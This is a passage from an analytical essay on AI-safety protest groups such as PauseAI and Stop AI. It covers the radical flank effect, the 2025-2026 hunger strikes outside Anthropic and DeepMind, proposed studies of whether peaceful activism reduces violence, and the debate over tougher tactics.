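PauseAI replies that frightened people will look for something to do whether or not PauseAI exists. It argues that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

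That reply combines two claims, that belonging to a group calms people down and that other members notice when someone becomes dangerous. Kirchner's case is evidence against the first and for the second. He had a cause, friends and plenty of nonviolent work, and allegedly still gave up on nonviolence, but those friends noticed and called the police. The Altman suspect had two years to join a PauseAI campaign and never did, so that outlet could not help him, and his 34 messages gave moderators little to judge him by.

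A trial of whether joining a peaceful group makes people less likely to become violent would have to measure something more common than attacks, such as whether participants think violence is ever justified to stop AI. If one in 10,000 people worried about AI would otherwise become violent, and joining halved that risk, a trial that counted attacks would need about 470,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

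An experiment could test Weiss-Blatt's claim by having each participant read either a warning about extinction, the same warning with a peaceful way to help, or an unrelated article, and then answer questions about violence. If the warning raised approval of violence and adding a way to help did not lower it again, the result would count against PauseAI. The researchers would have to exclude people in crisis for their safety, although Weiss-Blatt is most worried about these people. Court records could help make up for this exclusion by showing whether a defendant's violent thoughts began before or after an interest in AI.

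When PauseAI has more applicants than it can call, it could test its claim by choosing at random who gets a welcome call this month and who gets one next month, then surveying everyone just before the second batch of calls. If those already called approved of violence less than those still waiting, that would support the claim, at least for people willing to apply.

Even if Weiss-Blatt is right, it doesn't follow that campaigners should stop mentioning extinction. The heads of AI companies have also warned of it, so the warning would reach frightened people anyway. After the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" while asking people to calm their rhetoric. Campaigners could reasonably avoid telling anxious audiences that everyone will certainly die on a particular date. They could also offer a lawful way to act whenever they describe the danger.

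### The radical flank effect

Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI even though PauseAI rejects them. In a positive radical flank effect, a group that uses confrontational tactics draws attention to an issue and makes milder groups look reasonable. In a negative one, the public blames the whole movement for that group's actions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that both can happen, and that violence is particularly likely to damage the reputation of the whole movement.

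In 2022, the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group can increase support for moderates in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Every participant read the same description of a moderate group, but descriptions of a second group in the same movement varied. Support for the moderates rose when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, but not when it only made more radical demands. Participants seemed to judge the moderates by comparison, and identified with them more when the other group looked extreme.

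In six earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that actions such as blocking a road or vandalising property made people less supportive of the movement responsible. The two sets of results can both hold if the public distinguishes the group blocking the road, which loses support, from the group writing to politicians, which gains some.

Researchers at Social Change Lab, including Rogers, worked with Simpson to look for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

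That is a rise of about 37 people in the sample. There was no comparison group, because the protests were in the news across the country. A United Nations climate summit was taking place at the same time. The link with awareness makes coincidence less likely, but people who paid more attention to climate news that fortnight might have warmed to Friends of the Earth anyway.

The Lab also studied Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group announced that it had failed. But the Lab credits the protests with drawing much more attention to insulation, and Transformer reports that more moderate groups then won real policy changes. It is hard to know how much of this the protests caused, since rising energy bills would also have made insulation more popular.

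Evidence on violence is less encouraging. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests shifted towards the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. To estimate the effect of violent protests, he compared places where rain kept people indoors after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968 with places where it did not. He estimated that violence by protesters moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points that year. Simpson's results may differ partly because the participants read about violence on a screen, whereas these voters saw it on the news or in their own cities.

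Leicht doubts that AI safety would get the positive effect, because the public couldn't tell the radicals from the moderates and the two share funders. The studies support his argument. Simpson's participants read about two clearly different groups, and Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades before Just Stop Oil existed. Few voters could name any AI-risk group, and two that they might come across have similar names, PauseAI and Stop AI. A reader who mixes them up can't contrast one with the other. Shared funding matters less to ordinary voters, who rarely look it up, but opponents and legislative staff can.

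Which groups count as moderate can also depend on the audience. PauseAI is moderate next to Stop AI, but an official who deals mostly with think tanks may see it as the radical flank. In a 2024 Stop AI press release, Kirchner said that PauseAI might look radical to people in technology but not to the general public. If he was right, a blockade by a more radical group might make PauseAI more acceptable to AI researchers but do little for its standing with voters.

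PauseAI could test this with a fairly inexpensive survey. Everyone would read the same description of PauseAI, and two-thirds would also read a news story about a blockade. Half of those readers would see the name Stop AI in the story, and the other half an invented name that sounds nothing like PauseAI. If support for PauseAI rose only with the invented name, Leicht would be right about the confusion, and the remedy might be a new name.

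### The hunger strikes of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters after asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, started another outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* (2025) reported that three men were on hunger strike in the two cities by mid-September. Trazzi stopped after a week and Reichstadter after 30 days. Neither company responded, according to UnHerd.

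Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop, which was unlikely while its competitors continued. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all other major companies agreed to do the same (*Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*). Hassabis could have said that without giving up anything immediately. By February 2026 he had said he would support a pause in principle, which is close to what Trazzi wanted, but there is no sign that the hunger strike persuaded him.

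Some supporters wondered why the hunger striker chose Anthropic, which they saw as more careful than its rivals. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* answered that many Anthropic employees care about safety, so a hunger strike at the entrance might start arguments inside the company. OpenAI would also have been a harder place to protest, because Stop AI members had already got into trouble there for their blockades.

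Others wanted the community to give hunger strikes no attention. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, one commenter argued that a hunger strike mostly impresses people who already agree, harms the striker and encourages imitators. The commenter also reported the post to the moderators. Another commenter thought effective altruists were much too quick to conclude that such protests don't work, given how little evidence they had. Another critic said that people with time to think should work out exactly how a sacrifice would help before they risk their lives.

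The strikes reached beyond the forums through coverage in Business Insider and The Verge. But coverage is only the first of the four outcomes campaigners need to separate, and nobody seems to have measured whether readers' beliefs or behaviour changed. The risk of imitation is easier to see. Trazzi said he was there in support of Reichstadter, and a year later another young man sat down outside Anthropic.

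Elliot Callender, 22, began posting daily updates from there on 23 November 2026, four days after the company's shares started trading. Davis (2026) reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that several people joined Callender in skipping a Thanksgiving meal. A second protester, Sky Parker, planned to fast for four days. Callender said he could continue for 40 days or more.

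His main demand was that Anthropic "stop doing RSI", but he listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) sets them out. Four depend on a company or government:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic stops developing AI and spends at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
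- Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI development.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI within the country.

The other four are a decision that his time would be better spent elsewhere, a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours, and his health falling below limits he had set.

Including the health limits was sensible, and a doctor who could enforce them would make them safer. As a public demand, the list is much less effective than Trazzi's single sentence. TechSpot mentioned the warning label in its headline, and Anthropic could add a label without changing its research. If it did, Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI, so success would have produced two labels and no limit on RSI.

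### Whether to use tougher tactics

By 2 December Callender was on the tenth day of his fast, and Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, was asking whether the movement was ready for drastic measures. Pho noticed that AI safety advocates say the problem is urgent but are reluctant to do anything extreme about it. Reichstadter had made a similar point when he ended his own fast, writing that people with everything at stake "cannot stand by".

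Campaigners who believe in the danger can still have good reasons for restraint. If extinction is likely, it matters a great deal whether a tactic works or backfires, but a campaigner can't judge which a blockade would do from the strength of their belief in the danger. PauseAI US, for example, is trying to get its volunteers meetings in congressional offices, and an arrest might make those meetings harder to arrange.

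After attending a small, short PauseAI protest, Trazzi concluded that a company feels pressure only when people come every day and are "actually being annoying". That may be true of a company deciding whether to release a statement, but it is less convincing for one deciding whether to halt AI development, because a company that stopped alone would expect its rivals to carry on. Pressure on one company therefore works best with a demand it can meet by itself, such as a public promise to stop if the others do.

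Trazzi's next big protest was lawful. In March 2026 he helped organise the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco, which Reichstadter also joined. Futurism reported Trazzi's claim that it was the largest AI safety protest in American history. The same people can evidently move between tactics, so a group that won't organise a blockade or a hunger strike can still invite people who have tried one to its next march, provided they agree to follow its rules there.
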